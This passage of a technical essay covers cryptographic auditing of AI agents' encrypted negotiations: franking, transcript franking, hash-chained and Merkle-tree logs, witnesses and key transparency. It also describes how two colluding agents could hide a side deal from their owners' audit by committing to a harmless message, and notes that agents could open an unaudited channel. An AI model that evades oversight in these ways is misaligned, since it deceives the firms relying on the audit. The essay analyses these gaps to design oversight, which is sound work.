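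The seller's side knows that an auditor is present and can refuse to negotiate in front of one. This is the main difference from TeleMessage and from proposals to add hidden participants. We can also still reasonably call the channel end-to-end encrypted, because the auditor is one of the ends and appears under its own name. In practice, though, a supplier may not want the buyer's auditor to read its offers, particularly if the same auditor works for the supplier's competitors.

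An auditor that must answer questions a year later has to save the messages it reads. This weakens the group's forward secrecy even though the auditor's message keys change and expire like everyone else's, because a thief can steal the saved text instead of the keys. The auditor could encrypt that text to an offline key, but that would bring back the monthly keys and their drawbacks. The auditor's computer must also be reachable whenever the agents are talking, and if it belongs to a thousand groups, anyone who breaks into it can follow a thousand conversations.

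MLS has no read-only membership, so the agents' software has to be set to ignore anything the auditor sends. Otherwise, a hijacked auditor could issue instructions to the agents. The protocol also doesn't stop the two agents from opening another group without the auditor.

### Gateways and the dispute over TLS 1.3

Companies inspected their encrypted traffic long before they had agents. A TLS server proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the client trusts. To inspect traffic, a company adds its own authority to the trusted list on its machines. When an agent connects to its model provider, the company's gateway produces a certificate in the provider's name, decrypts and reads what the agent sends, then forwards it to the provider over a second connection.

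The gateway can alter messages as well as read them, and the agent has to rely on it to check the real provider's certificate. Many gateways have done this sort of work badly. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric and colleagues, 2017) found that interception had weakened the security of 97 per cent of the intercepted connections to Firefox's update servers, 32 per cent of those to a group of shopping sites and 54 per cent of those to the network company Cloudflare. A gateway also removes only the TLS encryption. If the message inside has its own encryption, as with Codex's tasks or anything sent over MLS, the gateway still can't read it.

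Banks and other firms with large data centres often preferred to monitor traffic passively, without intercepting the connection. Up to TLS 1.2, this was simple in one common mode, where the client chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-lived RSA public key. Monitoring equipment with a copy of the server's private key could decrypt any recorded connection that used this mode. TLS 1.3 removed it. When TLS 1.3 uses public keys to agree on a secret, it does so through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, normally with new secrets for each connection. The server's certificate key is used only for signing, so a copy of it can no longer decrypt the traffic.

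In September 2016 BITS, the technology division of a US banking association, asked the IETF working group to keep the RSA mode. Its members used passive decryption to detect fraud and intrusions, trace faults and satisfy regulators. They argued that collecting the same information from thousands of servers would be costly and incomplete, and that a compromised server could falsify its logs. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson answered no, explaining, "We're trying to build a more secure internet."

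*Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green and colleagues, 2017) next proposed that the server use the same secret y for many connections and share it with the monitor. The monitor could then take the client's g^x mod p from the traffic and raise it to the power of y to get the shared secret. A later draft by Housley and Droms would have required the client to agree to monitoring. The working group adopted neither draft. But the European standards body ETSI published a version with a reused y in 2018 as Enterprise TLS, and renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the use of "TLS".

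The main objection was again the lack of forward secrecy, since anyone who obtains y can read every recorded connection from the period when the server used it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this property of ETSI's protocol as CVE-2019-9191. Critics also pointed out that the method isn't confined to data centres. A public website could use it, by choice or because a government required it, and an ordinary browser would connect as usual. ETSI's specification calls for a notice in the server's certificate, but this does little for clients that don't check for it.

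The companies still had this need after the IETF declined to meet it. NIST, the US standards institute, addressed it in a practice guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, which it released as a full draft in January 2024. The guide covers only traffic inside an organisation's own network. It demonstrates gateways, Diffie-Hellman keys that the server reuses for a limited time, and exporting each connection's session keys from the server to a protected store.

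The exported keys seem the best of these for an audit. A break-in at the store exposes only connections whose keys are still there and whose traffic the thief has recorded, and the company can delete keys one connection at a time. The keys are also much smaller than the messages, and they decrypt the traffic that crossed the network, so the server can't log one text and send another by mistake. The server could encrypt the exported keys to the auditor's offline key, just as an agent would encrypt its copies. But the company also has to record the ciphertext, because the keys are useless without it.

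## How can a recipient prove what a sender wrote?

Suppose that a year after the pump sale, the seller's firm claims its agent never went below $910. The buyer's firm has the $840 offer on file, but it could have written that file itself. A signature from the seller's agent would let the buyer prove the offer to anyone, including a rival manufacturer from whom it wants a lower price. Message franking instead gives the buyer proof that only the platform that carried the message can check.

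Facebook introduced franking in 2016 for Secret Conversations, an end-to-end encrypted mode of its Messenger app. It wanted users to be able to report abusive messages, and it needed to know that users had not made those messages up.

### Facebook's design

The method, as Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) describes it, uses HMAC-SHA256, a message authentication code built from the hash function SHA-256, for two different jobs:

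T = HMAC(N, M)

R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context)

N is a fresh random number of 256 bits and M is the message with N added to it. The sender computes T, which is a commitment to M. The platform computes R with its own secret key K. The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time, and the sign ‖ means that the platform joins T and the context into one string. In the pump sale, the relay is the platform, and the $840 offer passes through it like this:

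1. The seller's agent writes "500 pumps at $840 each", draws N and adds it to the text to get M. It computes T, encrypts M for the buyer's agent and sends the ciphertext and T to the relay. It then destroys its other copies of N.
2. The relay cannot read M. It can't test guesses at the price against T either, because it doesn't know N. It computes R from T and the context "seller's agent to buyer's agent, Tuesday, 14:05", and forwards everything to the buyer's agent.
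3. The buyer's agent decrypts M, finds N inside and recomputes T. If the result differs from the T it received, it discards the message. Otherwise it saves M, N, T, R and the context.
4. A year later, the buyer's firm sends M, N, R and the context to the relay. The relay computes T from N and M, then computes R from T and the context. If this matches the R in the report, the relay knows that the seller's agent sent the $840 offer on that Tuesday.

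The relay doesn't have to store any messages or tags, since everything it needs except K arrives with the report. But Facebook changes K periodically, so a relay that serves auditors would have to keep its old keys as long as someone might bring a report. The recipient also has to keep what it needs to make a report. Messenger deletes the text of a disappearing message only some time after it expires, so that the recipient can still report it. An agent that clears its memory after each job would need a log for the same reason.

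The proof depends on the relay correctly identifying its users. If a thief had logged in as the seller's agent, the report would still verify. The report also does not show that the seller's firm had authorised its agent to go as low as $840.

### Cheating by the recipient or the sender

*Compactly Committing Authenticated Encryption Made Simpler* (Hirose and Minematsu, 2024) traces the theory to Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart, who formalised the kind of encryption that franking needs in 2017. They defined two security properties, each named after the party whose cheating it prevents.

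Receiver binding means that a recipient cannot report a message the sender never sent. Formally, nobody can find two different pairs (N, M) and (N′, M′) that both match the same T. To claim falsely that the offer was $790, the buyer's firm would need an N′ that gives the old T together with the false text, which would be a collision in the hash function. The firm could easily compute a new T′ for the false text, but it would then need a matching R′, which it cannot compute because only the relay has K.

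Sender binding means that a sender can't get a recipient to accept a message that the recipient can't report. For example, the seller's agent might encrypt the $840 offer but compute T from a harmless greeting. If the buyer's agent skipped the check in step 3, it would rely on the offer and discover the problem only when its report failed a year later. If it does the check, it discards the offer at once. It still can't prove to the relay that the seller's agent sent a faulty message, but it hasn't relied on the offer.

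### Encryption that does not commit

The separate commitment T is included because authenticated encryption protects against people who don't have the key, but need not protect against people who choose the keys themselves, as the parties to a dispute can. Without T, the relay could compute its R over the check value that authenticated encryption already attaches to each ciphertext, and the recipient could report a message by revealing the decryption key, but that report might not prove what the sender wrote.

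With some ciphers, a recipient can reveal a false key that decrypts the ciphertext to a message the sender never wrote. A toy cipher might encrypt a three-digit price by adding a three-digit key, digit by digit, and dropping the carries. The key 777 encrypts 840 as 517, but the key 827 also encrypts 790 as 517. A buyer who was offered $840 can reveal 827 instead of 777 and claim the offer was $790, and no one can refute him from the ciphertext alone.

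Real schemes add a check value that should make decryption with the wrong key fail. In AES-GCM, which protects much of the traffic on the web, that value comes from fast arithmetic whose result is unpredictable only to someone without the key. Someone who knows two keys can make one ciphertext that passes the check under both and decrypts to a different message under each. Researchers have found the same weakness in ChaCha20-Poly1305 and several other standard schemes. This weakness doesn't help an eavesdropper, which is probably why designers tolerated it for so long.

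Facebook's text messages were safe because they used HMAC for the commitment. For images and videos, Facebook used the faster AES-GCM, and its reporting software assumed that one encrypted file could hold only one picture. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fast Message Franking* that a malicious user could exploit this to send an objectionable image that the recipient saw but could not report. Moderators would have received an innocuous picture instead, which is a failure of sender binding. Facebook corrected its servers and paid the researchers a bounty. In the pump sale, if the attachment were the contract, an auditor could read different delivery terms from those the buyer's agent accepted.

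Committing encryption ensures that a ciphertext can be opened to only one message, whichever key somebody presents. *Efficient Committing Authenticated Encryption* distinguishes schemes that commit only to the key from schemes that commit to the key, the nonce (a number used once per message), the header and the message. An auditor should want all four, because the header often identifies the sender and recipient, and a scheme that commits only to the key might let someone present the same ciphertext with a different header.

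The main drawback is slower encryption. Facebook's method for text processes each message three times, and Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart reduced that to two. The scheme by Dodis and colleagues needs only one pass. It feeds the key and the message into a hash function block by block, uses the function's intermediate states to encrypt the message and keeps the final state as the commitment. With SHA-256, a one-kilobyte message takes at most 36 calls to the function's inner step. Dodis and colleagues also proved that no scheme as efficient as AES-GCM, with one block-cipher call per block of message and a small fixed set of keys, can provably achieve receiver binding. The difference in speed hardly matters for a negotiation in short text messages, but it would for agents that exchange large files.

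### A moderator who is not the platform

Facebook's design has the platform vouch for the sender, so the platform must know who the sender is. Signal can hide the sender's identity from its own servers, which would then have no sender identity to put in the context. Facebook's design also makes the platform the judge of every report, whereas the pump firms may prefer an auditor independent of the relay.

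*Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) proposes a scheme of the same name that deals with both problems. The sender makes a signature that only the recipient and a designated moderator can check, and the platform carries it. Rahalkar and Virgaonkar's survey of content moderation schemes describes its three algorithms. The seller's agent signs its offer with Frank, and the buyer's agent checks the signature with Verify before accepting the offer. In a dispute, the auditor runs Judge with its own secret key. The buyer's agent can't run Judge without that key, so the scheme must again provide sender binding, a guarantee that any signature that passes Verify will also pass Judge.

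The construction draws on an older idea, the designated verifier signature. In its simplest form, such a signature proves that its maker holds either the seller's secret key or the auditor's. The auditor knows it didn't make the signature, so it concludes the seller's agent did. Others can't rule out that the auditor made it.

Tyagi and colleagues made this precise with three more algorithms, which forge signatures. Nobody is supposed to need them, but their existence shows what a signature fails to prove:

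- Forge needs no secret key at all. Its output looks genuine to everyone except the people who hold the recipient's or the moderator's key.
- RForge uses the recipient's secret key. Its output looks genuine even to somebody who has stolen that key, though not to the moderator.
- JForge uses the moderator's secret key, and its output looks genuine even to other people who have that key.

A thief who steals the auditor's key therefore can't prove to the world what the seller's agent wrote. But the thief can use JForge to fool the auditor, so the auditor can trust reports only while its key is secret. The platform's timestamp is also lost unless the relay supplies one separately.

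Tyagi and colleagues built their scheme and judged it fast enough to deploy. A later design is ten to a hundred times faster because it splits the work between two servers and uses no public-key operations. *Onion Franking*, by Gregoire, Pierce and Eskandarian, still describes abuse reporting for systems that hide metadata as in its infancy, and extends it to networks that conceal who is writing to whom by passing messages through a chain of servers.

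### Proving a conversation

A genuine message can mislead when the reader doesn't see what came before it. Suppose the pump negotiation begins with two quick messages from the buyer's agent, "Can you deliver by 1 March?" and "$790 a pump?" The seller's agent replies, "Yes, agreed." If the buyer's firm reports only the last two messages, the seller appears to have accepted $790.

The relay's timestamps show that the reply reached the relay after the $790 offer, but the seller's agent may have sent it before receiving the offer. With ordinary franking, the buyer's firm also can't prove its own side of the conversation. A recipient can report what it received, but the buyer's agent could have sent a faulty ciphertext, and nobody has confirmed that the seller's agent could read it.

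Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, solve these problems by having the platform certify when each message arrives as well as when it leaves. The platform keeps two counters for each party, one for messages sent and one for messages received. After each event it issues an acknowledgement, which contains the type of event, the two parties, the commitment T and the current counters of the party that sent or received the message. A MAC under the platform's key protects the acknowledgement, and both parties get a copy. In the example, the counters might run like this:

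| Event | Buyer's agent (sent, received) | Seller's agent (sent, received) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends the delivery question | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer sends the $790 offer | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Seller receives the delivery question | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Seller sends "Yes, agreed" | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Seller receives the $790 offer | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Buyer receives "Yes, agreed" | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

If the buyer's firm now reports only the offer and the reply, it has to submit the acknowledgements for both. These show that the seller's agent had received only one message when it sent the reply. The $790 offer was the second to arrive, so the reply can't have been an answer to it. The offer was also the second message the buyer's agent sent, so the report leaves out an earlier one, which the moderator can ask for.

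The moderator can use the same arithmetic to measure any gap in a report. If a party's sent counter rises by a and its received counter by b between two reported events, then a + b − 1 other events happened in between. The moderator doesn't learn what the messages contained. A firm can therefore withhold a message openly by submitting its acknowledgements without N, which shows the moderator where the message belongs in the conversation but not its text. Messages after the last one in the report leave no gap, so the relay would have to compare the report with its current counters to detect them.

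In an earlier proposal by Chen and Fischlin, the agents' own software attaches the order of events to each message, so a dishonest agent can lie about what it had received. Namavari and Ristenpart proved that no scheme can rule this out unless the platform certifies message arrivals. If the relay records only what each agent sends, its record shows the question, the offer and the reply in that order whether or not the seller's agent had read the offer, so a judge can only guess at random whether it had.

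### What transcript franking guarantees

The security definitions are games against an attacker. They use a causality graph, in which each point is a sending or receiving event and an arrow connects the sending of a message to its receipt.

In the game for transcript reportability, the attacker controls one agent and tries to leave the honest one with messages it has accepted but can't report. The attacker wins if any selection of messages from the conversation fails to verify, including messages the honest agent sent. With Namavari and Ristenpart's scheme, the attacker never wins, because the moderator repeats the same check on T that the recipient's software made.

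In the game for transcript integrity, the attacker controls both agents. It wins if the moderator accepts a report whose graph contradicts what really passed through the platform, or two reports that contradict each other. The proof gives this bound:

P(false transcript) ≤ P(forged MAC) + P(commitment with two openings)

With HMAC-SHA256 in both places, both terms on the right should be negligible. A third game shows that unreported messages stay confidential. All of this assumes that the platform records events honestly. The parties don't have to trust the platform with their text, but a dishonest platform could misstate the order of their messages.

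The platform does little extra work. It computes two MACs for each message between two parties, compared with one in Facebook's design, and keeps four counters per conversation. In a group of 50 agents, it would keep 100 counters and, for each message, issue 50 acknowledgements, one for the sender and one for each recipient. The recipient's software also has to confirm to the platform that the message passed its check, which can take another round trip. To avoid that trip, the platform can issue the acknowledgement on delivery and cancel it if the recipient complains.

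Counters are more inconvenient for a large service, where ideally any server could handle any message without first looking up the conversation. One variant avoids this lookup by having each agent keep its latest acknowledgement and send it with the next message. The server checks the acknowledgement, raises the counter and issues a new acknowledgement. An agent can't skip ahead without forging a MAC, but it can use an old acknowledgement twice to create two versions of the same point in the conversation. If someone reports both of the resulting acknowledgements, their identical total counts prove to the platform that the agent cheated.

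One unsolved problem is that a recipient can read a message and refuse to confirm it, which leaves the sender unable to report what it sent. The sender's software can detect that the message arrived but wasn't confirmed and end the conversation, but it can't prove to a moderator that the recipient refused.

### Whom a report convinces

By design, franking removes part of the deniability that Signal's designers wanted, because the recipient and the platform can together prove what the sender wrote. The designer of a franking scheme can still choose whom this proof can convince.

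| Evidence with the message | Who can check it, besides the sender |
|---|---|
| MAC under a key the two agents share | The recipient |
| Facebook's franking | The recipient and the platform |
| Asymmetric franking | The recipient and the designated moderator |
| Ordinary digital signature | Anyone |

Facebook calls the protection against everyone else "third-party deniability." An outsider who sees R can't check it without K, and Facebook could have produced any R. This protection depends on K staying secret. If K leaked, anyone could check the old tags, and a tag provably stored before the leak would be good evidence.

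Cryptography can't stop the platform from confirming the buyer's report, though. A court could order the relay to check the report and then believe the answer. Leiken and Park, of New York University, question the usual inference from "anyone could have forged this transcript" to "nobody can authenticate it". The inference is valid in a mathematical model, but real audiences also consider who had a motive to forge a message and whether the rest of the evidence fits. A judge who hears that the relay confirmed the $840 offer is unlikely to care that the relay could in theory have lied.

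The 2021 blog post *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* describes franking, which Messenger already has, as a potential foundation for tracing, and calls it "secure traceability cloaked in the veneer of abuse reporting". This is partly right, because the tag exists so that the platform can attribute a message to its author, and users can't choose whether their messages carry one. But the platform learns nothing until a recipient reports a message, and then it learns only who sent that message to that recipient. Unlike the true tracing schemes that researchers have proposed, franking doesn't let a single report reveal everyone who passed the message on.

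Two firms that want an enforceable contract should have their agents sign the final terms, because a court can check a signature without relying on the relay. Franking suits the negotiation beforehand. The seller's agent can offer $840 knowing that the buyer can prove the offer to the relay or an agreed auditor, but not to the seller's other customers.

### When both agents want to hide something

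Every form of franking depends on a recipient who is willing to report. If the seller's agent offers a price of $800 in return for a fee to a certain consultant, an honest buyer's agent can prove that it made the offer. An agent deceived by a malicious message won't report it, but its owner can do so later if the agent's software saved M, N and the tags. If the buyer's agent has accepted the arrangement, however, the relay holds a commitment that nobody will open.

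Two colluding agents can conceal a deal even if their owners require them to open every message at the end of a negotiation. With transcript franking, the relay could tell the owners that nine messages had passed and only eight were open, but the agents can open all nine and still hide the deal. The seller's agent encrypts the offer of a fee but computes T from a polite remark about delivery. The buyer's agent should discard this message in step 3, but accepts it. When the auditor asks for the message, the buyer's agent produces the polite remark, and every check succeeds. Transcript integrity covers the case where both agents are dishonest, but it guarantees only the number and order of messages and that each commitment has one opening. It can't guarantee that the opening is the text the recipient read, because the relay never sees that text.

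If the relay lets the agents keep the counters, colluding agents can falsify even the count, because only they could report the proof that an acknowledgement was reused.

For a similar reason, Codex users would gain little from franking. The developer's machine, which acts as the relay, could store a commitment to each task and later check an opening against it. But OpenAI controls both ends, so the developer would get an opening only if OpenAI chose to provide it.

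## How can an outsider tell that a log has not been changed?

Message franking lets a recipient prove what a sender wrote, and an audit copy keeps the text. But whoever stores the copies can usually edit them. Suppose the buyer's firm keeps the log of the pump sale, and a purchasing manager wants to change the recorded price from $840 to $890 per pump. On 500 pumps, he could pocket the $25,000 difference. The auditor needs a way to detect the change.

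### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry has a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash. The last hash, called the head, therefore depends on every entry in the log.

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. The log holds the seller's opening price, the buyer's offer, the agreed price and the quantity.

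| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash if the agreed price is 890 |
|---|---|---|
| 910 | 910 | 910 |
| 790 | 160 | 160 |
| 840 | 960 | 010 |
| 500 | 220 | 570 |

If the manager changes only the 840, the entry no longer matches its hash of 960. If he also replaces the 960 with 010, the next entry no longer matches its own hash. To hide the change, he has to recompute every hash from the changed entry to the head.

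Hashing requires no secret, so anyone who holds the whole chain can change an entry, recompute everything after it and present a log that verifies. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the old head, 220. A hash chain therefore reduces protecting a long log to protecting one short value, which someone outside the firm has to keep.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual IETF draft like SLIM, proposes a hash-chained log format for AI agents, meant to meet logging requirements including the AI Act's. Before hashing a record, the software writes its fields in a standard form, so that two programs get the same hash from the same data. Formatting and hashing take about 0.1 milliseconds per record, or about 2 milliseconds with a digital signature. A timestamp from an outside service takes another 50 to 200 milliseconds. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6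 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year. Sharif says the timings are for "commodity hardware" but doesn't describe the tests. The timings are plausible, though, and suggest that overhead is no reason to leave out a hash chain.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much tampering a chain reveals. Their system records each tool call an agent makes, along with details such as who approved it. They edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain revealed all the reorderings and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later hash covered it. Grouping the entries into Merkle trees, described below, raised detection to 100 per cent.

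These figures apply to a careless intruder who leaves the old hashes in place. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and adds each decision to a hash chain. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot access. Kodathala acknowledges that a more careful intruder with full control of the gateway's database could still rewrite the entire chain. This would be detectable only if the operator had stored the chain's head elsewhere. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, including two database writes, which is so fast that the data had probably not reached the disk.

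### Deleting each key after use

A MAC on each entry stops an intruder from recomputing the log only if he doesn't have the key. The software needs the key to write each new entry, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key and can recompute every MAC back to the beginning.

Bellare and Yee described a solution in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997). In a simple version, it works like this:

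1. The agent's software and the auditor agree on a secret starting key K1.
2. The software computes the MAC of entry 1 with K1.
3. It computes K2 = H(K1), deletes K1 and uses K2 for entry 2. It continues in this way for every entry.
4. The auditor, who has kept K1, can compute all the later keys and check every MAC.

An intruder who breaks in just before entry 1,000 finds the key K1000. He can forge that entry and all later ones, but he can't work backwards to K999, so he can't alter the first 999 entries without detection. Bellare and Yee call this property forward integrity. It resembles forward secrecy, which keeps old messages from being read after a key theft.

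A key can also cover a short period instead of a single entry. The logging service in many Linux systems offers this as an option and changes the key every 15 minutes by default. An intruder could then alter entries from the current period, but not older ones.

Schneier and Kelsey added encryption in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their software derives a separate encryption key for each entry from the same changing secret. An intruder can neither alter nor read the old entries on the machine. The trusted computer that holds the starting secret can give an investigator the keys to selected entries. This suits an encrypted channel because the log doesn't have to be a readable archive of everything the agents wrote.

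The intruder can still delete the most recent entries. He can't write replacements, since he lacks their keys, so the log ends at the last entry he left. The auditor will notice the gap if the software is supposed to write something at regular intervals, such as an hourly entry confirming that it is still running.

Forward integrity does not help much against the firm itself. If the manager saved a copy of K1 on the first day, he can rewrite the whole log. The auditor could do the same, so a valid MAC proves nothing to the seller. Forward-secure digital signatures remove the need to trust the auditor, because anyone can check them with a public key, but a manager who saved the first signing key could still rewrite the log.

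aiAuthZ has a similar limitation. The gateway shares a MAC key with each user, so its operator could have produced any user's MAC itself. Kodathala concedes that the record therefore can't convince an outsider who distrusts the operator. The same applies to the gateway's receipts, which are QR codes that contain a MAC. They are at least durable: 94 per cent still verified in tests that included screenshots, cropping and image compression, whereas an ordinary signature over the image file failed as soon as the file changed.

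### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry against the head of a hash chain requires data from every later entry. In a log of 2^20 entries, a proof for the first one would contain more than a million hashes, about 34 megabytes, even if the chain covered only a hash of each entry. A Merkle tree reduces the proof to 640 bytes.

For the four entries in the pump log, the operator builds the tree from the bottom:

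- The bottom level holds a hash of each entry: a = H(910), b = H(790), c = H(840) and d = H(500).
- The middle level holds a hash of each pair: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
- The top is the root, H(ab, cd).

Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to check that the third entry is 840. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of d and ab. The auditor hashes 840 to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the root, then 840 was the third entry when the operator computed that root. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. With 2^20 entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each.

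A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H(ab, c), when the log had three entries. After the fourth entry, the operator sends ab, c and d. The auditor recomputes the old root from ab and c, then the new root from all three. If both are right, the first three entries and their order are unchanged. If the manager had changed 840 to 890 in the meantime, he could not have found values that produce both roots. For a log of 2^20 entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes, and the auditor needs to keep only one root between visits.

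A log that uses a hash tree should hash entries and pairs of hashes differently, for example by putting a different byte in front of each. Otherwise someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last entry when the number of entries is not a power of two, so the list A, B, C has the same root as A, B, C, C. The sequence number in each record should reveal the repetition, but a verifier has to check it.

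Bindschaedler and colleagues start a new tree after every 100 entries and hash its root together with the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Logging an entry took 48 microseconds with the full system and 20 with plain logging, so the system seems to add about 28 microseconds, not the 48 they report. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging. Most of these tests used synthetic tool calls on a single Apple computer, but a replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent also showed only a small delay. Closing a batch takes longer, up to about 30 milliseconds if the recorder also prepares an entry for a blockchain, but the recorder could do this work in the background.

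### One log with two histories

Suppose the relay now keeps the log. Its operator could show the buyer's auditor a tree with a price of $890 and the seller's auditor a tree with $840. Each tree is valid, and the operator can extend both with correct consistency proofs for years, as long as the two auditors never compare roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested logs that split at ten different positions, and neither hash chains nor Merkle trees detected any of the splits.

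A witness is an independent party that compares roots for the readers and remembers the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. A witness that has signed a root from the $890 log will not sign one from the $840 log. Witnesses need only roots and hashes, so they can check a log whose entries they are not allowed to read.

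Some witnesses may collude with the operator, so readers should require several signatures. Suppose there are n witnesses, of whom f are dishonest, and readers accept a root with k signatures. To keep two histories alive, the operator needs 2k signatures. The n − f honest witnesses each sign one history, and the f dishonest ones can sign both, which makes n + f signatures at most. The operator therefore fails if

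2k > n + f

If one of five witnesses is dishonest, readers need four signatures, because with a threshold of three, two conflicting histories could each get enough signatures. But if the dishonest witness refuses to sign and an honest one is offline, no new root can get four signatures and the log stalls.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain instead of witnesses. Their software anchors each new root by writing it to the blockchain, where all readers see the same value. With this, they detected all ten splits. At the prices they assume, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An intruder can still rewrite entries that the software has not yet anchored. At one entry per second, the intruder has up to 100 seconds to do so. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper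 network to $22.95.

A blockchain is useful to parties who have no agreed intermediary, such as two strangers whose agents meet once. The pump firms already have a contract and can name their witnesses in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an agreed log or timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper in such cases. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes that an independent "evidence custodian" run the log of an agent's actions, so that the agent's operator does not control its own record.

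### Certificates and messaging keys

The most widely deployed logs of this kind record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's domains, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google had no systematic way to find out that the certificate existed.

Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, published a remedy called *Certificate Transparency* in 2013. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle tree logs, and domain owners search the logs for certificates they didn't order. In September 2015, Google discovered from the logs that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had mistakenly issued certificates for google.com without permission. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018.

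Certificate Transparency also has weaknesses that matter to designers of agent logs. A log may take up to a day to add a certificate, so it first returns a signed promise to do so. Browsers generally check this promise and not an inclusion proof, so others have to check whether the log actually added the certificate. The designers expected readers to detect split histories by exchanging roots, but this never became common practice, and witnesses are largely a response to that. A tiny error can also break a log. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, made a log run by the certificate company DigiCert permanently inconsistent, and the log had to stop accepting certificates.

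Key transparency applies the idea to encrypted messaging. An agent usually gets its partner's public key from a server. When the buyer's agent requests the seller's key, a dishonest server could substitute its own, read each message and encrypt it again for the seller. The channel would still appear end-to-end encrypted to both agents.

With key transparency, the server has to publish its directory of keys as a log. The seller's software regularly looks up its own name and raises an alarm if it finds a key it didn't create. If everyone sees the same directory, the server can't give the buyer's agent a false key without exposing that key to the seller. Someone at the seller's firm still has to respond to the alarm.

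A public directory could reveal who uses the service. *CONIKS* (Melara et al., 2015) addresses this by having the server compute each user's place in the tree with a secret key. Others can check the result but can't compute it themselves, so someone who looks up one name can't work out the others. WhatsApp introduced a key directory based on similar ideas in 2023, and since 2024 the network company Cloudflare has checked that each new version of the directory extends the last.

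The auditor of the pump sale can also use such a directory to find the key needed to check the signature on the contract. The seller's agent may have changed its keys several times in a year, and the directory can show which one was listed on the day of the sale.

### What to log when the content is secret

A chain or tree can contain any kind of data, so the entries don't have to be readable. There are three usual choices:

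| Log entry | What the auditor needs later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | The decryption key | If the key leaks, anyone with a copy of the log can read the message |
| Commitment H(r, m) | The message m and the random number r | The entry is useless if the firm loses or withholds them |
| Plain hash H(m) | The message m | Anyone with a copy of the log can guess a short message |

If the log holds ciphertext, the agents should use committing encryption, so that each entry has only one opening. A commitment is usually the better choice for a log that outsiders can copy, since it takes only 32 bytes and no key can decrypt it. Engineers often call the commitment a salted hash and r the salt. Many systems store the salt next to the hash, which would defeat the purpose here, so the firm has to keep r secret until it opens the entry.

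Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and replaces them with plain SHA-256 hashes, including one for each task that an agent delegates to another. Sharif writes that a hash of the content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". This is true of a long document, but anyone can recover a short value such as a price by hashing guesses until one matches. The draft's sample log contains an input hash that begins 9f86d081884c7d65, which is the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". Adding a secret random number to each input before hashing it would prevent this.

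Inclusion proofs make the problem worse. The proof for 840 in the four-entry tree contains d, the hash of the next entry. With plain hashes, an auditor allowed to see only the price could work out the quantity by guessing.

A log's metadata reveals something even when its commitments are perfect. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each action but leave the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity readable. Their system also adds a blockchain entry after every 100 actions, so a competitor could see when an agent is busy. Publishing a root at fixed times would hide this.

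Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) face the same difficulty in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, another individual IETF draft, which uses a different format. A single digital signature covers the record of a whole session, including messages, tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model provides. A transparency log can add a receipt proving that it registered the record. The session's identifier, the agent's vendor and the start and end times remain visible even if the rest is encrypted. The signature doesn't cover these visible copies, so a careful auditor should take the details from the signed part instead.

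The format also has a field for reasoning that the model's provider has encrypted, so an owner could hold a correctly signed record that it can't fully read, much like the Codex user. Birkholz and colleagues give no measurements of speed or size. They warn that a signature shows who produced a record but not whether its contents are true. They were less careful in their slides for an IETF meeting, where they advertised "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

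### Erasing an entry

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The right does not apply if, for example, the law requires a firm to keep the data or the firm needs it for a legal claim. Where no exception applies, the right conflicts with a log designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

Take an agent that books a medical appointment and passes on the patient's name and complaint. The clinic can prepare for erasure as follows:

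1. Its software encrypts the message m with a fresh random key and stores the ciphertext outside the log.
2. It draws a random number r and puts the commitment H(r, m) in the log.
3. If the patient later requests erasure, the clinic destroys the key, r and every readable copy of the message.

As with the auditor's monthly keys, destroying the key also makes old backups of the ciphertext unreadable. The commitment stays in place, so every chain and tree that contains it can still be verified. If another firm's agent received the message, that firm has to delete its copy too.

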